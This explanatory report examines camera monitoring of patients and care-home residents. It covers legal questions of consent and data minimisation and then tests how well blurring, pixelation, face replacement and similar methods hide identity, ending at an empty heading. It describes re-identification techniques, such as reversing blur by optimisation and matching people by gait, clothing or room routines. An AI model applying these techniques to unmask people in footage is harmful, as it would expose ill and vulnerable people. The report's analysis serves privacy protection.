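# Camera monitoring of patients and care-home residents: privacy, consent and identifiability

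## What care-setting cameras do and which questions they raise

Hospitals, psychiatric wards and care homes increasingly film people in the rooms where they sleep. A vision-based monitoring system is a fixed camera in a patient's or resident's room with software that analyses the video and alerts staff when someone falls, gets out of bed or stays too long in the bathroom. Some products also measure pulse and breathing rate from the video. Nobody watches the video for most of the day and night. Other cameras in these rooms only record, or stream the video to a relative. The people who install cameras want to prevent falls, self-harm and abuse. Critics point out that those being filmed are ill, sometimes undressed, and often unable to refuse or leave.

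### Who installs the camera

The organisation that provides the care often installs the cameras. On English psychiatric wards the main product is Oxevision, made by Oxehealth, which announced in August 2025 that it was becoming LIO. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, reported that around 40% of NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, use it. Presumably that means trusts with psychiatric wards, since general hospitals do not use it.

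Trusts differ in how widely they use Oxevision. The *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), from the Lampard Inquiry, the public inquiry into deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, covers four of them. Oxford Health has the cameras in 25 of its 26 mental health wards. East London has them on 13 wards, but only in seclusion areas, where staff isolate very disturbed patients. North East London was still adding bedrooms in the first half of 2024, then reviewed the system in July 2025 and has since stopped using it on most wards. South London and Maudsley no longer has it because one patient's placement ended and a seclusion room moved to a suite without the equipment.

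In the United States, the large-scale projects are in general hospitals. AdventHealth, a Florida-based chain, aims to equip 13,000 rooms in 57 hospitals by the end of 2026 with computer-vision cameras, digital whiteboards and door signs that connect to the patient's record. The American Hospital Association's *Why Health Systems Are Increasingly Investing in Smart Rooms* (2026) calls this the largest project of its kind. UCHealth's *New AI upgrades in hospital rooms will enhance patient care and communication* (2026) describes virtual monitoring tools in patients' rooms across the system's 15 hospitals.

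Dementia care is another large market. SafelyYou, an American company whose cameras detect falls, says it reaches more than 1,000 senior-living communities and 50,000 residents. The care operator Senior Lifestyle (2026) uses the system in private rooms in its memory-care units. British care homes seem to be further behind in adopting such technology. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) points providers to an optical fall sensor built into a lamp and to software that analyses a resident's face for signs of pain, but says many have yet to adopt any AI.

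Elsewhere a relative buys the camera. Americans call these devices "granny cams", and Newsday describes them as small cameras that families put in a nursing-home resident's room, typically because they worry about abuse or neglect. Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, who study the state laws on the subject, note that a camera meant to protect a resident also exposes that resident, any roommate and the care workers. ElderLawAnswers' *The Rise of 'Granny Cams' in Long-Term Care Facilities* counts nine states with laws allowing such cameras in 2020 and 19 by 2025. Newsday's list, which includes states with guidelines only, has 17. The number of cameras in use is unknown. In Florida, where no law addressed the cameras in 2025, some homes banned them and many families resorted to hiding them, according to analysts at the Florida Legislature.

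Finally, the state can require cameras. South Korea requires them in residential homes for older people, of which there were 5,976 at the end of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *2025 Facility Service Long-term Care Institution Regular Evaluation Conducted*. The number of homes that film may be lower, because a home can go without cameras if all its residents or their guardians agree, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's 2023 Q&A for the homes, *장기요양기관 CCTV 설치·운영 관련 Q&A*. Since September 2023, South Korea has also required cameras in operating rooms where patients are unconscious. Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Installation of CCTV in Hospital Operating Rooms Starting from the 25th* reports that the hospital must record the operation if the patient or guardian asks.

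### One alert at night

The most detailed public account of how a vision-based monitoring system works is the evidence of Ms Cozens, Oxehealth's head of patient safety, in the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025). She gave the example of a nurse who is busy with the patient in room 2 in the middle of the night when something happens in room 6.

The camera in room 6 sits in a housing about a metre long, where the wall meets the ceiling. Two infrared lamps beside it let it work in the dark. It picks up no sound. At this point staff learn nothing about the patient. The patient cannot tell from the lamps' faint red glow whether the camera is filming, because the lamps can glow even when the camera is off.

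Software monitors the picture constantly. It registers whether the room is occupied, whether a second person has come in, and whether the occupant has gone into the bathroom. In the background, it also estimates pulse from tiny changes in skin colour with each heartbeat, and breathing from the rise and fall of the chest. It charts an average for each five-minute window with at least 75 seconds of usable signal. The software labels this data with a room number, and staff connect it to a patient because they know who sleeps there. If a different patient were alone in the room, the software would chart that person's pulse without flagging the mistake.

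If the patient in room 6 lingers at the door, the room's tile turns amber on the ward's tablets and on a monitor in the nurses' office. If the patient stays there, the tile turns red and a recorded voice calls out "Alert, alert". Each provider chooses its own triggers and timings. At the Essex trust, three minutes in the bathroom triggers an alert. When Cozens gave evidence, providers could not yet adjust these settings for individual patients. Anyone who can see a screen can tell that the person in room 6 is standing at the door or has been in the bathroom for more than three minutes.

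In American hospitals, the person who receives the alert may be somewhere else. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional night shift, drawn from real nurses' experiences, in which a "virtual nurse" sends a ward nurse to a patient at risk of falling. The ward nurse never learns the virtual nurse's name or location, and presumably the patient doesn't either.

If the trust's rules allow it, the nurse in room 2 on the English ward can tap the red tile and see up to 15 seconds of live video in which software pixelates the patient's whole body. This is meant to be enough for the nurse to decide whether to run to the patient, call a colleague or finish the current task.

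Staff can also open a clear view, again for up to 15 seconds, when they want to measure pulse and breathing. The nurse uses it to confirm that the right patient is in the room and lying still. The software then freezes a frame and marks in blue the areas it will measure, so the nurse can see if it has wrongly picked the rise and fall of an air mattress. Staff therefore see more of a patient during a routine check than during a possible emergency. Cozens conceded that several customers had raised this, and said the company had blurred the alert view to protect privacy.

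Anyone holding a tablet can open the clear view without logging in, unless the provider has turned on a login requirement, which has been an option since early 2025. In July 2024, staff on Grangewater, an Essex ward, started the pulse-and-breathing check 17,550 times, or well over 500 times a day, according to a monthly usage report. They got a reading 7,884 times, but every start gave access to clear video of someone's bedroom. Cozens did not accept that the figures meant repeated failed attempts, and said they needed the context of the ward.

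When someone resets an alert, a log keeps the time, the type of alert, the number of seconds until the reset and the device used. The log then marks the alert as "Resolved", which Cozens confirmed means only that somebody reset it. A manager reading the log the next day can see how quickly staff reset the alert, but not whether anyone went to room 6.

A trust can choose to keep the last 24 hours of clear video, encrypted and stored on its own site. The system deletes footage after 24 hours unless the trust has asked to save that part. Oxehealth has supplied a number of such clips to trusts after incidents. After 24 hours, it can sometimes supply blurred video instead. An investigator may therefore see clearly what the nurse on duty saw only as a pixelated shape, and the video may also show the nurse who eventually entered the room.

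Footage can also be put to secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's care. NSUN, a British network of people with experience of mental distress, reports that the campaign group Stop Oxevision drew the inquiry's attention to research that used video from these cameras and was deemed unethical by the Health Research Authority. Patients will probably never have met the researchers or had reason to expect them to see the footage.

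### How this differs from ordinary CCTV

Ordinary CCTV mostly records so that someone can check the footage later if there is a reason to. South Korea's Ministry of Health and Welfare says in its answers to nursing homes that constant watching is not the purpose. A resident or relative who suspects abuse or an accident asks to see the footage, and until then the home keeps the recorder and screen locked away and may leave the screen off. A home may also appoint someone to watch at particular times, such as at night, to prevent accidents. The home must keep footage for at least 60 days and delete it before 90, unless someone has asked to see it or it relates to an accident, so most of it will be deleted without anyone having viewed it.

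Some vision-based monitoring systems keep video for only 24 hours, but their software analyses all of it and produces information about the person that no human observer had recorded, such as a chart of breathing through the night, a sleep report or a summary of a week's activity in the room. Staff can export these reports, which remain after the video is deleted. Deleting video quickly is therefore less reassuring than it would be with a camera that only records.

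### Why a bedroom is different from a corridor

Many American nursing homes already have cameras in corridors and dining rooms, according to Newsday. Residents are normally dressed there, and other people can see them anyway. In their bedrooms, residents undress, carers wash them or change their incontinence pads, and they may be confused, in pain or dying. Someone at home who dislikes a camera in one room can move to another. Some patients and residents have less choice, because a detained psychiatric patient can't go home, a resident who can't get out of bed can't leave the room, and a patient in seclusion is confined to one room.

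South Korea's rules generally restrict cameras more in more private spaces. Cameras in corridors and shared living rooms must run day and night. Cameras in a bedroom may film only if every occupant or their guardian has agreed. If one of four occupants refuses, staff unplug the recording cable. Cameras are banned in bathrooms, toilets and changing rooms, and violators can be prosecuted.

Oxehealth also keeps its cameras out of bathrooms, but some psychiatric wards have no bathroom doors, for safety reasons, so the bedroom camera can see through the doorway. The company covers most of the doorway in the picture with a black box. The box hides the patient, but the software still times how long they have been in the bathroom because the bathroom alert depends on it. Staff can also pause the system while they give intimate care, but they have to remember to do so.

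Psychiatric patients are disturbed even without cameras. Staff check on every patient at set intervals, day and night, in some cases every 15 minutes, and may have to switch on a light or shine a torch to see whether the patient's chest is moving. Cozens argues that the camera can replace some of those visits and let people sleep. Patients can also come to harm unseen in their bedrooms. Cozens told the Lampard Inquiry that one provider credited the system with drawing attention to three attempts by patients, within two weeks, to use a ligature in a doorway. That account comes from one customer's email and proves little about the average ward, but it explains why providers want cameras in the rooms where people least want to be filmed.

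### Recognition, agreement and need

Most disputes about these cameras concern whether the person can be recognised, whether they agreed to be monitored, and whether the camera captures more than its purpose requires. The law has terms for each of these questions.

Recognition matters because European and UK data protection law covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. A clear clip of a patient's face is plainly personal data. The pixelated view is harder to classify, because a stranger might not be able to tell who the patient is, but a nurse who opens it by tapping the tile for room 6 knows. Cozens described this view as "not personally identifiable data". The nurse would also know who is meant by a log entry that places the occupant of room 6 in the bathroom at ten past three. The law puts most of the responsibility for personal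 data on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use them. For Oxevision, the controller is the trust, according to Cozens. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor.

Consent is free, specific and informed agreement that the person can later withdraw. It requires capacity, the legal ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Capacity can change over time and differ between decisions. A patient may lack it on the night of admission and have it by the end of the week, and a resident with dementia may be able to choose lunch but not to decide whether to accept a camera. When a person lacks capacity, someone else has to decide, and countries differ on who. In South Korea, a guardian decides only if the resident is too impaired to judge.

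The question of need falls under data minimisation, the legal principle that the controller must collect, show and keep no more personal data than the stated purpose requires. The blurring, the 15-second limit and the 24-hour deletion are all attempts to follow it, but one can always ask whether a system could collect less. A fall detector has to distinguish lying on the floor from lying in bed, and it is not obvious that it needs to capture faces to do so. The American Hospital Association reports that Emory Healthcare in Atlanta watches for imminent falls with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Before switching anything on, controllers are supposed to consider such alternatives in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned and how to reduce them. Need also depends on whether the system works, because even 15 seconds of blurred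 video is unnecessary if the system prevents neither falls nor self-harm.

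## When a person can be recognised in room footage

A video camera that covers a whole room will usually capture faces, even though a fall detector may not need them. How recognisable a face is depends on its size in pixels, the angle, the light, and whether anything blocks it. People who know the ward or the home can often identify someone without seeing their face.

### How many pixels a face gets

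Camera installers plan with pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one metre of the scene at a given distance from the camera:

pixels per metre = image width in pixels ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))

The width of a camera's view is twice the distance from the camera multiplied by the tangent of half the viewing angle. Suppose a high-definition camera in the corner of a room has a viewing angle of 90 degrees and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so at 3 metres the view is 6 metres wide. That gives 320 pixels per metre, or about 51 pixels across a face 16 centimetres wide. At 6 metres the view is twice as wide, and the same face gets about 26 pixels.

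Whether 51 pixels are enough depends on the edition of IEC 62676-4, the international standard for planning video surveillance. The 2014 edition set 125 pixels per metre for recognising a person and 250 for identifying one, so the example camera could identify someone at 3 metres and recognise them at 6. The second edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), replaced those levels in October with seven new ones, from 20 pixels per metre to 1,500. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera maker Axis, describes what a viewer can make out at each level. The table lists the four highest levels and the greatest distance at which the example camera reaches each one.

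| Level | Pixels per metre | Pixels across a face | What a viewer can make out | Example camera reaches it up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | 125 | 20 | People and their movements, but no personal characteristics | 7.7 m |
| Characterise | 250 | 40 | Type of person, gait and behaviour | 3.8 m |
| Validate | 500 | 80 | Whether this is a particular known person | 1.9 m |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | 240 | Identity, with high certainty | 0.6 m |

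The revision therefore moves the example camera at 3 metres from "identify" to "characterise", although its picture has not changed. Michael Meissner, who led the revision, gives the reasons in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025). The old figure of 250 pixels per metre dates from analogue television and assumed that viewers could clearly identify a person whose body filled the height of the screen. But forensic image experts said that nobody can identify a person from video "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of proof the old definition required. Meissner adds that 500 pixels per metre is enough for most face-recognition software, and that the figure of 1,500 comes from passport photos.

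A pixel density below 500 pixels per metre is weak reassurance that a hospital's cameras can't identify people. The thresholds help security planners who want identification to succeed, but they don't guarantee that it will fail at lower densities. Axis warns that a camera can miss a threshold and still serve its purpose, and that the levels apply to people looking at a screen, not to software. Bad light, poor optics and heavy compression can also spoil a picture that has plenty of pixels. Pixel density also depends on the camera. A 4K camera in the same corner, with an image 3,840 pixels wide, gets 640 pixels per metre at 3 metres.

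### Angle, light and covering

The formula does not account for which way the face is turned. A camera near the ceiling captures mostly the hair and forehead of someone standing beneath it, but may capture more of the face when the person lies on their back. *GaitFace* (2026), a collection of footage for research on border surveillance, includes tests of face-recognition models at distances of up to 100 metres and from raised cameras. Accuracy fell at extreme distances and with steep views, though it stayed high when the camera had optical zoom. Because bedrooms are small, the steep view matters here rather than the distance.

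Facial recognition software can identify people even in near-darkness. For *A Clinical Trial Evaluating the Efficacy of Deep Learning-Based Facial Recognition* (2024), Sadahide, Itoh and colleagues photographed 100 patients at a Japanese hospital with an iPad. The patients sat or lay down, with their eyes open or closed and with or without a mask, in good light and in the near-darkness of a ward at night. Software compared each photo with a reference photo of the same patient, using a threshold high enough that it never accepted the wrong person. In simulated sleep, with closed eyes and dim light, it confirmed the patient in 298 of 300 photos. Masks reduced the success rate more, from 99.7% to 90.8%, although the rate was still 100% for masked patients who sat up with their eyes open.

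The conditions were easy in other ways. The photos had 12 megapixels, the light came from the front, and the patients could all follow instructions. The researchers chose an iPad partly because it has a higher resolution than fixed cameras. Confirming that a face belongs to one named patient is also easier than searching for it among many. Two of the seven authors work for Glory, which makes the software. The trial shows that sleep and near-darkness do not by themselves make a face unrecognisable, but it used dim visible light, so it does not show how well the software would work on infrared images from a ward camera.

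In intensive care, equipment and bedding can hide a patient's face. *Non-Contact Physiological Monitoring in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* (2026) reports that oxygen masks hid 6.1% of the image area on average and cloth coverings 5.9%, often over the parts of the face that the software needed. A hand over the mouth or a blanket up to the nose presumably has a similar effect. Staff also sometimes need the space where a camera would work best. *End-to-End Machine Learning Framework for Facial AU Detection in Intensive Care Units* (2022) reports that the camera cart had to be kept out of the way, often far from the patient, and that some of the images lost detail as a result.

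### Faces that software misses

Software has to find a face before it can match or blur it. Face detectors work very well on ordinary photographs but much less reliably in hospitals.

The most extreme figures come from operating rooms. For *DisguisOR*, Bastian, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded keyhole surgery on animals with four cameras and marked 4,913 visible faces by hand. In the hardest scenes, staff wore masks, caps and gowns, and the surgical lights often blocked the view. From one of the cameras closest to the operation, a standard detector missed 83.1% of the faces, and it still missed 47.2% after being adapted to operating-room images. The researchers then combined depth measurements from all four cameras, fitted a 3D body model to each person, and projected the face back into each picture. This reduced the miss rate to 2.2%, but a bedroom with one camera lacks the extra views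 that the method combines.

Newborns' faces are also hard to detect. In *InfantFace*, Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues (2026) tested three off-the-shelf detectors on hospital video of babies undergoing painful procedures. The detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faces and false alarms, was 0.98 or 0.99 on a public collection of photos, but 0.54, 0.81 and 0.85 on the babies. The researchers' own detector reached 0.96 after training on the clinical video. But such training may not carry over to other babies. Bin-Obaid and colleagues cite a detector by Hausmann and colleagues whose accuracy fell from 99% to 62.7% on a separate set of 14 infants.

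Results for adults in intensive care vary. In *The Intelligent ICU Pilot Study* (2018), the detector that scored 0.54 on newborns scored 0.94 on 65,000 video frames that each contained at least one face. Picking out the patient's face from those of staff and visitors was harder, with a score of 0.80, or 0.75 when the patient was delirious. A different program found a face and read its expression in 70.1% of 3.2 million frames.

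The sickest patients seem to be the hardest for software to detect. *Detecting Visual Cues in the Intensive Care Unit* (2023) notes that its face detector performed worst on patients who had a ventilator or feeding tube on their face, though it gives no miss rate. In *Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024), software detected people in bed less reliably than people standing up, because thick covers hid most of their bodies. That is a problem for any system that has to locate the whole body before it can pixelate it.

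Software can't match a face that it hasn't found, so a missed face makes the patient safer from automatic recognition. But if the hospital relies on the same software to blur faces, anyone who watches the video can see the missed face. Blurring also has to work on every frame, whereas a recogniser may need only one good frame. A 15-second clip at 15 frames a second has 225 frames, so a detector that misses 2.2% of faces would leave the patient's face unblurred in about five of them. Using several cameras makes the problem worse, which is why Bastian and colleagues count a face as found only if the software finds it in every view where it is visible.

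One program may find a face that another misses. *Exploration of factors affecting webcam-based automated gaze coding* compared two programs on the same webcam video. One found a face in 99.9% of frames, while the other found one in 46.4% and missed many faces that were tilted or lit from the side. If the hospital's blurring software misses a face, a better program could therefore still recognise it.

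### One resident in forty

Even perfect blurring of every face would leave other ways to recognise a person. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes hiding the face as one part of hiding the person, since recognition systems can also use body shape and gait. A viewer of care-home footage can often recognise a resident without relying on either.

Identifiability can be measured using information theory. One bit of information halves the number of people someone could be, so singling out one of N equally likely people takes log₂(N) bits. That is roughly 33 bits for one person among the world's population of about eight billion, and about 5.3 bits for one resident in a home of 40. If all 40 have their own room, the room number supplies all 5.3 bits, and seeing the face adds nothing to the identification. In a home with 20 double rooms, the room number supplies 4.3 bits, and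 seeing which bed the person got out of could supply the remaining bit.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, caution that such calculations assume every description is equally common, which is rarely true. They calculate the average chance of a correct guess instead. If eight of the 40 residents are women with walking frames, someone who sees a blurred woman with a walking frame has a one-in-eight chance of naming her. If only one resident is a tall man in a wheelchair, blurring does not hide his identity. The average chance across all residents is the number of distinguishable groups divided by the number of residents, so 40 residents in ten groups give 25%. That average can look safe even when a few unusual residents have no anonymity.

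Routines narrow down the possibilities further because the software records when people come and go. If a resident leaves for dialysis on the same three mornings each week, or has a daughter who visits at four, anyone who knows that timetable could pick out the resident's log even without the room number. *Expanding the attack surface* used people's habits to match records of their movements and grocery purchases to individuals, and accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

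A stranger doesn't know who sleeps in which room, at least until they see a list. Someone who wants to share footage more widely might therefore remove the room number and the time, but the footage would still show the person's body.

### Recognition by body and gait

Software can often recognise operating-room staff on video, even though they dress alike and cover their faces. *Beyond Role-Based Surgical Domain Modeling* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 13 people filmed in surgical clothing during 11 simulated knee operations over six months. The researchers gave their software ten labelled clips of each person, then had it identify the person in new clips of three seconds at most. It was right 86.19% of the time with depth cameras, which capture height and build in three dimensions, and 70 to 74% of the time with ordinary colour video. Random guessing would be right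 about 8% of the time. These results undermine an assumption in *DisguisOR*, published two years earlier by several of the same researchers, that the face was the main thing left to hide under such clothing.

Clothing can make people easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues also tested recordings of five people who wore their own clothes and shoes under surgical gowns. The software told them apart with about 97% accuracy from colour video alone, and seemed to rely mainly on their heads and shoes. Residents who wear the same cardigan or slippers every day are presumably just as easy to tell apart.

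Gait recognition works on footage of people walking. Typically, software reduces each frame to the outline of the body, sometimes adds the positions of the joints, and turns the sequence into a list of numbers. It then finds the most similar list among labelled clips. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods by how often that closest match is the right person. The best results are 92.7% on CCPG, a set of videos in which people change their clothes or bags, 87.8% on SUSTech1K, which was filmed outdoors, and 85.6% on Gait3D, which was filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket. The test groups have 100 people for CCPG and 800 for SUSTech1K (*Sketch It Out*, 2026), and 1,000 for Gait3D (*Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, 2026). Body pose alone, without the outline, is less revealing but still far from anonymous. *MHRGait* (2026) reports 67.8% on SUSTech1K and 68.2% on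 CCPG using pose alone.

These scores come from software trained on other people in the same set of videos, and it does much worse on unfamiliar footage. Lin and colleagues' own model fell to between 26% and 47% overall on SUSTech1K and Gait3D when they had trained it on other footage. After training on the supermarket videos, it recognised 83.8% of people in CCPG when their bags varied, but 15.0% when they had changed all their clothes. So a good part of gait recognition may be recognising clothes. On the night-time clips of SUSTech1K, the best reported score was 63.1% and most methods got less than half right, though an infrared camera might do better.

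None of these people were patients, either. A camera can't record the gait of someone who can't leave their bed, and it records little from someone who walks only four steps to the bathroom. Illness, surgery and sedatives can also change how a person walks from one week to the next. But a limp or a stoop could make a resident easier to recognise than a healthy person.

Whole-body recognition systems combine several traits to try to compensate for the weaknesses of each. *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) explains that faces work best in sharp frontal pictures and fail at a distance or from the side, while gait and general appearance become less reliable when clothes or posture change. *TransFIRA+* (2026) describes one way to combine traits. The software scores the similarity of the face and of the body separately, puts both scores on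 a common scale and merges them. If no face is visible, the face counts as zero and the result depends on the body alone. If someone pulled up the blanket, such a system would still search for a match, but the result would be less certain.

People are easier to identify in a small, closed group. Rocher and colleagues give the example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. By their model, it would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. A home of 40 is smaller than any of these groups, which helps anyone trying to identify a resident. They would still need labelled clips for comparison, which are hard to get for strangers in a supermarket. But in a home with single rooms, a week of video from room 6 mostly shows the same resident, so the room number labels the clips.

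## How well blurring, silhouettes, depth images and skeletons hide identity

De-identification means changing or removing data so that others can no longer readily recognise the person shown. With camera footage, this ranges from blurring the face to keeping only the positions of the joints. Removing more of the picture usually makes the footage less useful for care, but it doesn't reliably make the person harder to identify, because software can tell people apart by outlines, distances from the camera and joint positions that would mean little to a nurse.

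### How researchers measure protection

One test of these methods gives software a de-identified clip and a list of people, and measures how often the software picks the right person. Random guessing is right 1/N of the time in a group of N people. In a group of 40 that is 2.5%, so software that correctly identifies 10% of clips is four times better than chance, even though it is usually wrong.

For faces, researchers more often test whether software can still match the de-identified face to the original. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. The researchers set the score needed for a match so that only, say, one in 1,000 pairs of different people would reach it, then count how many de-identified faces still match their originals.

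The result depends heavily on how the recogniser was trained. A recogniser trained on normal pictures may fail on a pixelated face only because its training included none. An adaptive attacker takes footage of people whose names they know, runs it through the same de-identification software and trains a recogniser on the output. The survey by Wei and colleagues mentions work from 2006 that showed pixelation to be vulnerable to this method, under the name "parrot recognition".

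Few researchers test anonymisation against adaptive attackers. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 papers on software that recognises what people are doing while hiding who they are. Twenty of the papers used naive attackers and three used adaptive ones. *SEBA* (2024), a framework for testing anonymisation, cites Hanisch and colleagues, who argue for assuming a strong attacker because anonymisation should protect everyone, including the most vulnerable.

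An adaptive attacker, who trains a recogniser on blurred footage, is fairly realistic on a ward. A stranger would struggle to get labelled footage, but a supplier or hospital that keeps clear and blurred video of the same patients already has it. In a care home with single rooms, room numbers could label the blurred video without any clear video.

### Blurring and pixelation

Gaussian blur, the most common kind, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Pixelation divides the region into blocks and fills each one with its average colour. A viewer can still tell whether the patient is standing, lying down or with someone. Hiding faces also barely affects software that analyses bodies. When Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, trained software to map the body's surface using photos in which a single block of colour covered each face, its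 score fell only from 63.5 to 61.2.

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) showed that neural networks could sometimes recognise faces, objects and handwritten digits after blurring or pixelation. The attacker didn't need to know which features had survived, because the networks learned to use them during training. Mahloujifar and colleagues object that such early experiments used small datasets with few possible answers, and quite fine pixelation.

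Their own work found an important difference between the two methods. Blurring spreads information around but destroys little of it. With perfectly precise arithmetic, no two pictures would give the same blurred result, so one could undo the blur exactly. Real software rounds its numbers, which loses some detail, but the researchers found a way to undo most of the blur anyway. Their program starts with random noise, blurs it with the same settings, compares the result with the blurred picture, and adjusts the noise to reduce the difference. It repeats this 5,000 times. In symbols, it looks for

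x* = argmin‖y − G(x)‖

where y is the blurred picture, G is the blurring operation and x is the candidate original. The method fails on pixelation because a vast number of pictures share the same block averages. The pixelated picture is itself a perfect solution, since pixelating it again changes nothing.

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested blurring and pixelation on digits and number plates, to avoid identifying real people. On photos of house numbers, an ordinary digit-recognition model was right 94% of the time on clear images and 57% after light blurring. Reversing the blur raised that to 84%. When each digit was reduced to a grid of 4 by 4 blocks, the model was right 26% of the time, and trying to reverse the pixelation didn't help. But a model trained on pixelated digits was right 55% of the time. Accuracy came close to chance only with a grid of 2 by 2 blocks.

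It is hard to say what this means for faces. Guessing among ten digits is easier than guessing among 40 residents, and the attack on blur assumes that the attacker knows the exact software and settings. But video gives the attacker hundreds of frames, in which the blocks fall on slightly different parts of the face.

Even coarse pixelation leaves a lot of the body visible. The high-definition camera in the earlier example captures a face 51 pixels wide at 3 metres, so a 4 by 4 grid over the face has blocks about 13 pixels wide. If the software pixelated the whole body with blocks of that size, a person 1.7 metres tall would still be about 42 blocks high, enough to show build, posture and the colour of a cardigan. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes a similar problem in an early study of people working from home on video. Any blur weak enough to show what they were doing failed to hide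 who they were, because movement and context revealed their identity.

### Replacing the face

Another approach replaces only the face. Software finds the face in a clear picture and generates a new one, ideally with the same pose and expression, so that a nurse could still tell whether the patient was grimacing.

An early method of disguising faces, k-Same, groups k faces and replaces each with the group's average. This guarantees that a recogniser is right at most 1/k of the time, or 20% if k is 5. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker has other information, even just a room number.

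Newer methods produce more convincing faces, but many of them do little to hide identity. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on 99,928 photos of 2,069 people, using three modern face recognisers. With the recognisers set to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, three methods hid 93 to 96% of faces, seven hid at most 27%, and the other two hid none. These were ordinary recognisers, so attackers who adapted theirs to a particular method would presumably identify more faces.

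Two of the three successful methods, TI-DIM and TIP-IM, add faint noise that disrupts recognition software. A person watching the video would still recognise the patient. The third, CIAGAN, replaces the face, but it preserves the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth so badly that a doctor couldn't check for facial weakness.

Redrawing the face also tends to destroy the tiny changes in skin colour that software uses to estimate pulse. On videos of ten people, CIAGAN scored 0.25 out of 1 for preserving the pulse signal. DeID-rPPG, which was designed to preserve it, scored 0.91 but was one of the two methods that hid nobody. At present, a system that has to both read the pulse and hide the face well would have to measure the pulse first, from clear video.

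The same method can do well in one test and badly in another, so a supplier could truthfully quote either result. G²Face was among the seven methods that hid at most 27% of faces. But in *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025), recognisers matched only 0.1 to 1.1% of the faces that G²Face had changed, also at a false-match rate of one in 1,000. The two tests used different photos, partly different recognisers and perhaps different settings for G²Face.

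Attackers can also try to reconstruct the original face before matching it. *SEBA* cites Todt and colleagues' finding that most methods of face anonymisation are at least partly reversible. RiDDLE, another face-replacement method, left fewer than 1% of faces matchable in the ordinary test in which G²Face did well. But *HYDRO* (2026) reports that faces reconstructed from RiDDLE's output still contained enough information to find the right person in the dataset. *NullFace* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Recognisers re-identified about 0.1% of its faces, and 0.31 to 0.35% after an attempt to undo the change by applying part of the procedure again. However, this tested only one kind of reversal, and it is a weaker test than training a recogniser on the output.

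Some methods are deliberately reversible, which a hospital might want so that it can hide a patient's face day to day but recover it after an assault. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* describes one. Recognisers matched 0.3 to 0.6% of its anonymised faces, and the recovered faces were good enough to re-identify people. The patient's privacy therefore depends on who can run the recovery.

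Replacing the whole body hides clothes and build as well. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) tested this with software that recognises people by their overall appearance. The software relied so heavily on colour that even a slight change could make it fail. The test is weak because an attacker could adapt by ignoring the colours that the method changes.

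### SafeTriage: a stroke patient's movements on another face

A stroke can make one side of the face droop or move less than the other. Training software to spot this requires videos of patients' faces, which hospitals can rarely share. Cai, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTriage*, tried to solve this by transferring each patient's facial movements to a synthetic face.

The researchers used videos of 113 patients who came to the emergency department at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas with a suspected stroke. MRI scans confirmed a stroke in 66 of them, and the other 47 had other conditions. Each patient did two speaking tasks on camera, and the videos lasted about a minute on average. Some patients were lying in bed, and the backgrounds and lighting varied.

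SafeTriage marks the positions of the facial features in the first frame of the video and traces the edges around the eyes, nose and mouth. An image generator, trained on 2,000 public photos, then draws a new face with the patient's head position and facial asymmetries. A program called LivePortrait tracks how the patient's face moves from frame to frame and makes the new face move the same way. Drawing the asymmetries into the new face matters because LivePortrait was trained mostly on healthy people and tends to smooth out a crooked mouth.

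To test whether the synthetic videos preserved the signs of stroke, the researchers used DeepStroke, a program that classifies patients from video. They adjusted it to catch about 71% of strokes in each test, roughly the rate of the hospital's triage staff, so the results differ mainly in the share of patients without a stroke that it correctly cleared. That share was 50.4% when DeepStroke was trained and tested on real videos, 49.8% when it was trained on synthetic videos and tested on real ones, 46.8% when it was trained on real videos and tested on synthetic ones, and 32.2% when both sets were synthetic.

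Synthetic videos were almost as good as real ones for training this program, but the program had little diagnostic accuracy to lose. It was right about 62% of the time on real videos, and labelling every patient as having had a stroke would have been right 58% of the time. The expert check was also limited. One clinician compared synthetic videos with the originals, but only the 38 of 113 that all four raters had judged very realistic. The clinician found the same diagnostic patterns in about three quarters of those 38.

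There is less evidence on privacy. Cai and colleagues compared frames from the real and synthetic videos with one face recogniser, VGG-Face. The similarity scores were below 0.6, and the program's default threshold for a match is 0.68. They conclude that the videos leak very little about identity, but the test shows only that one ordinary recogniser didn't match the new face to the old one. It didn't cover an adaptive attacker, who might use the features of the patient that SafeTriage deliberately preserves, such as an unusual droop or a habitual way of moving the mouth. The method also leaves the patient's voice unchanged, so a hospital would have to remove the sound.

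### Silhouettes, depth images, heat and radar

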